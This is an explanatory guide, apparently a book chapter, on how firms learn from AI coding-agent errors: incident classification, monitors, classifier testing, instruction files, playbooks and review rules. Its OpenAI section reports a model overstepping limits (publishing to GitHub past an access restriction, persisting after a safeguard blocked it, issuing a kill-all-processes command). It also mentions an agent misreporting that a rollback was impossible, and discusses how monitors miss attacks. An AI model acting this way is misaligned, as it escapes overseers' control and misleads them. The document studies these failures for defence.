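| The basic design or a misread task | Low | None | Moderate, the whole change | The agent starts again with a better instruction |
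| Unclear, or still there after two fresh starts | Low | None | Close to the cost of writing it | A person does it by hand, or the firm drops it |
| Nowhere: the change is a duplicate or unwanted | Irrelevant | None | None | Drop it |
| In work already released or used | Uncertain until checked | Payments, messages, changed records or dependent work | High | Quarantine, roll back and compensate, then choose how to replace the work |

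## OpenAI's paused agent and teams' rule files: learning from errors

Correcting or discarding a faulty change doesn't stop the agent from making the same mistake again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company tried to prevent repeats after a new model overstepped its limits during internal use.

### The pause and the return of access

OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and was using it internally, on a limited scale and under monitoring. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user. The new one often kept trying and sometimes got past the restriction.

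In one case, the model had found a better way to train a small language model for a public benchmark. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to open a public pull request on GitHub. The model opened one, although a restriction on outside access should have stopped it. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task and carried on after a safeguard blocked its first attempt. Each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome, so checking actions one at a time can miss the problem.

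OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour, and the company paused access. It writes only that "we" did so and doesn't name the person or team with that authority. It then turned the observed failures into tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that checks the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue after a false alarm. OpenAI also gave users a clearer view of what the model had done in a long session.

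Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access under continued monitoring. On 20 July, several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention since then.

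OpenAI did not publish the number of replays, the share of actions caught or a score that the safeguards had to reach, so it seems to have relied on its own judgement when it restored access. The severity ratings are also hard to assess. One of the missed actions was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out. A firm should rate such an action by what it would have done if it had finished, since the next one may not time out.

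### Six steps after an error

OpenAI's response broadly follows a cycle that other firms can use: record the error, classify its cause, contain the damage, make a change, test the change on cases that weren't used to develop it, and watch for recurrence. In an emergency, containment can't wait for classification.

The record should include the agent's instructions, commands, permissions and model version. For the GitHub incident, it would show at least three causes: two conflicting instructions, a weakness in the restrictions, and a model that kept looking for a way around them. Each needs a different fix. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented this pull request but left the weakness in place. Repairing the weakness would have blocked this attempt but not made the model less likely to look for another weakness.

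OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but this only partly contained the information. Other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The model had published a useful training technique. If it had published a customer file instead, closing the pull request would also have come too late.

The replay was a limited version of the testing step because it used situations in which the model had already failed. It is evidence that the safeguards catch familiar failures, but they might do worse on new ones. OpenAI also notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a replay, so a run without problems may be luck. The model faced new situations in the weeks of use after it returned, but OpenAI could count only the circumventions it noticed.

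### Testing on attacks the developer has not seen

Anthropic used new cases when it strengthened Claude Code's classifier, the model that decides whether the agent's riskier actions may run. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, with recommendations, and kept another set secret. Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more information about the project, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on the secret set.

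On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. For the two sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the secret set is better evidence because Anthropic could not have adjusted the classifier to those attacks.

Suppose the secret set had also started with a 12% miss rate and contained 1,000 attacks. The old classifier would have missed 120 and caught 880. The new one would catch about 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the 880, leaving 78 misses, or 7.8%. Someone who looked only at the total would not see the 18 new misses. If those 18 attacks would do much more damage than the 60 newly caught ones, the change could increase the expected loss. A firm should rerun old cases after every change and examine any whose results got worse.

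It should also rerun harmless cases. Anthropic does not report whether the stronger classifier stops more legitimate actions, and it warns that 7% is not the miss rate in real use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses. If Doctronic tuned its agent to escalate fewer prescriptions, it would instead need to check for more wrong renewals, the obvious risk of that change. Once a developer has studied the failures in a secret test set and adjusted the system, the next test needs new cases.

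### Where to keep a lesson

Suppose the online shop's coding agent has twice written a checkout feature that loses the discount when the customer changes the basket. The shop could store the lesson in five places. One is an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, a text file that coding agents load at the start of a session.

| Place | What the shop would add | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
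| Instruction file | "Recalculate discounts whenever the basket changes" | Takes a minute to write | The agent may overlook it, especially in a long run |
| Automated test | Enter a code, change the basket, check the total | Checks every change in the same way | Catches only this fault |
| Permission rule | No release of checkout changes without approval | Works even if the agent ignores its instructions | Delays correct changes too |
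| Reviewer's checklist | "Try the discount with a changed basket" | Suits checks that need judgement | Depends on the reviewer's attention |
| Model's training | Similar failures as training examples | May help in every project | Usually only the vendor can do it, and other behaviour may change |

The test is the best choice for the discount because the correct total is easy to calculate. A test would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent needed a narrower credential. An instruction works better when the rule has many reasonable exceptions or when a mistake does little harm.

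*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI learned to turn written lessons into tests. The team used Codex to build an internal product of about a million lines and wrote none of the code by hand. It first put its guidance into one large AGENTS.md file. The file left less room for the task, many rules went out of date, and the agent could not tell which ones still applied. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents, which a separate agent checks for outdated passages.

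When a written rule did not work well enough, the team turned it into a test or a linter (a program that searches code for forbidden patterns). The error messages include instructions for fixing the fault, so the agent sees them only when it needs them. Before automating its clean-up, the team spent every Friday removing poor code. Lopopolo does not compare the project with a similar one, and *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, points out that all this was much more work than maintaining rule files.

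### Do instruction files help?

More than 60,000 public code repositories contain an instruction file for agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help four coding agents solve real software tasks. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written such a file.

When the agents generated the file themselves, their success rate fell by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could be due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files also increased the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23%.

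The agents did act on the files. They used one software tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The instructions led them to test more and read more code, which explains the extra cost. Descriptions of the project's layout, which vendors recommend, did not help the agents find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what an agent can't find elsewhere in the project, such as an unusual convention.

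A smaller experiment with newer models also found no clear benefit. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code solved 53.3% without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had usually built most of the solution but made a mistake in its design or details that no fact in the file would have prevented. With so few tasks, though, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

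Both studies measured whether agents solve more tasks, but a team usually adds a rule to prevent one particular mistake. A rule to keep customer data out of logs could work every time without raising the success rate, because the tests may not check the logs. In one of Khatri's projects, for example, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt with the file, compared with 3.7 times without it. The comparison covers only four tasks, with fewer runs on three of them, and Khatri made it while trying to explain the running times, so the result needs confirmation. A shop that adds a rule about discounts should also count how often discounts still fail.

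### Playbooks built from experience

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports more success with notes that a system writes from its own attempts. One model attempts a task, a second extracts lessons from the result, and a third turns these into short entries for a playbook. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. Ordinary software adds the entries and removes duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole playbook.

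On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications such as email, the average score rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score still reached 57.2% when the system had no correct answers to learn from, because the system could see whether its code had run properly. A financial document labelling task provided no such signal. When the system updated its playbook there without correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, apparently because wrong lessons had entered the playbook.

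The separate entries matter because a model that rewrites all its notes can lose most of them. In one test of an earlier method, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122 in a single step. Accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Gloaguen and colleagues' findings. The playbook came from repeated attempts at similar tasks with a usable signal of success, while many instruction files describe a project in general terms. A firm whose agent handles thousands of similar refunds is closer to the playbook's situation, provided it eventually learns which refunds were wrong.

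### Rules for automated reviewers

Teams can also write a lesson as a rule for an AI model that reviews code. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test, Codex found 98% of the rule violations when it had the project's rules, compared with 58.3% in the control condition. The size of the gap isn't surprising, since some rules record facts that a reviewer could hardly guess, such as which outside program still depends on an old name. OpenAI also tested safe changes but did not publish the false-alarm rate.

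Srikanth suggests testing each new rule on three changes: one that violates it, one that looks similar but is safe, and one that is unrelated. This takes a few minutes and catches a badly worded rule before it annoys anyone.

Cursor's review tool Bugbot writes such rules itself. It learns from developers' downvotes, their replies to its comments, and problems it missed that human reviewers point out. Zhao writes in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that the tool first tests a candidate rule on new changes, activates it if supporting evidence accumulates, and can disable it if developers keep reacting badly. The tool has generated more than 44,000 rules this way.

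Cursor says developers now resolve 78% of Bugbot's findings before merging, up from 52% at its launch in July 2025. Zhao attributes this rise entirely to the company's earlier experiments, so it isn't evidence that learned rules work. He also treats findings that developers leave unresolved as false alarms. But a developer with a deadline may ignore a real security fault, and another may accept a pointless suggestion to get the change merged. If developers regularly put off fixing one kind of fault, Bugbot could learn to stop reporting it.

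### What review records leave out

Anyone who learns from review records has to decide what an approval means. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 910 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. If a developer trained a classifier on those decisions, 86% of the dangerous examples would be labeled "safe". Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a classifier that allowed everything would match 97% of their decisions.

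Cases that nobody reviews have no label. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds and an automated filter flags 100 of them for an employee to review.

| | Wrong refunds | Correct refunds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged, not reviewed | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

If the employee judges every flagged case correctly, the records contain only the 40 wrong refunds that the filter flagged. The filter therefore appears to catch every error, although it catches only two thirds. The 20 missed refunds may also have a different cause. If the filter looks for large sums and forged photographs, the misses might be small refunds under an outdated clause. Lessons from the flagged cases would then only help the filter find the kinds of errors it already catches.

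If the employee also checks a random 180 of the other 900 refunds, she will find about four wrong ones on average. The chance that she finds none is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If she finds four, the shop can estimate that there are about 20 in total, since she checked a fifth of the refunds. The estimate is rough, because the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 47. Even so, the shop now knows that the filter misses errors, and it has four examples to investigate.

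The sample must be random, because if the employee picks refunds that look suspicious, she may repeat the filter's choices. She also has to check the sampled cases carefully. If she recognises only 60% of wrong refunds, she will find two or three instead of four, and the shop will estimate about 12 missed errors instead of 20.

### Incident reports without blame

Some mistakes enter the records only if somebody admits them. An engineer who approved a dangerous command without reading it may be the only person who knows, particularly if nothing broke. If she expects punishment, she has reason to keep quiet, and her approval stays in the log as evidence that the command was safe. A blame-free incident report describes what people and systems did, what the people knew at the time and why their actions seemed reasonable, without deciding who deserves punishment.

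This also produces more useful explanations. A team can fix little after a finding of "user error", such as the one that followed Amazon's outage in March. Asking why an AI tool relied on an outdated wiki can lead to a change that also protects the next engineer.

Even a blame-free report needs to assign each repair to someone who must finish it by a certain date and answer for it if a known weakness stays open. OpenAI's public account names no employees, which may make staff more willing to report problems. But a firm's internal report should name the role that can pause the agent, so that whoever notices the next failure knows whom to call.

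OpenAI advises Codex users to ask the agent for a retrospective when it makes the same mistake twice, and then to update AGENTS.md. The agent's explanation can help the team decide where to look, but it may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. The team should therefore check any explanation against the logs before basing a rule on it.

### When every error becomes a rule

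Adding a rule after each incident can make an automated reviewer worse, even if each rule is sensible. Suppose each rule raises a false alarm on 0.5% of good changes, independently of the others. Ten rules would then wrongly flag about 5% of good changes, and 100 rules would flag 39%. At that rate, developers will probably start to ignore the reviewer's comments.

Long lists of rules also run into technical limits. Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation caps the rules for one review at 100,000 characters, beyond which the tool may omit some. A team that adds a rule after an incident could unknowingly push out an older one that still matters. Users can ask Bugbot to list the rules it applied and those it left out. A longer list can also contain rules that contradict each other, as the instructions about Slack and GitHub did.

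OpenAI's advice to wait for a mistake to recur is reasonable for untidy code or a misnamed file. If an agent deletes a database, the team should restrict its permissions the same day, because waiting for a second case would be reckless. For errors in between, the team can apply the break-even rule for checks, counting false alarms and maintenance against the check.

Teams also need a way to remove rules. Each rule could have an owner, a review date and a link to the incident behind it. On the review date, the owner can run the old cases with and without the rule. If the results are the same, the team can follow Srikanth's advice and leave the rule out.
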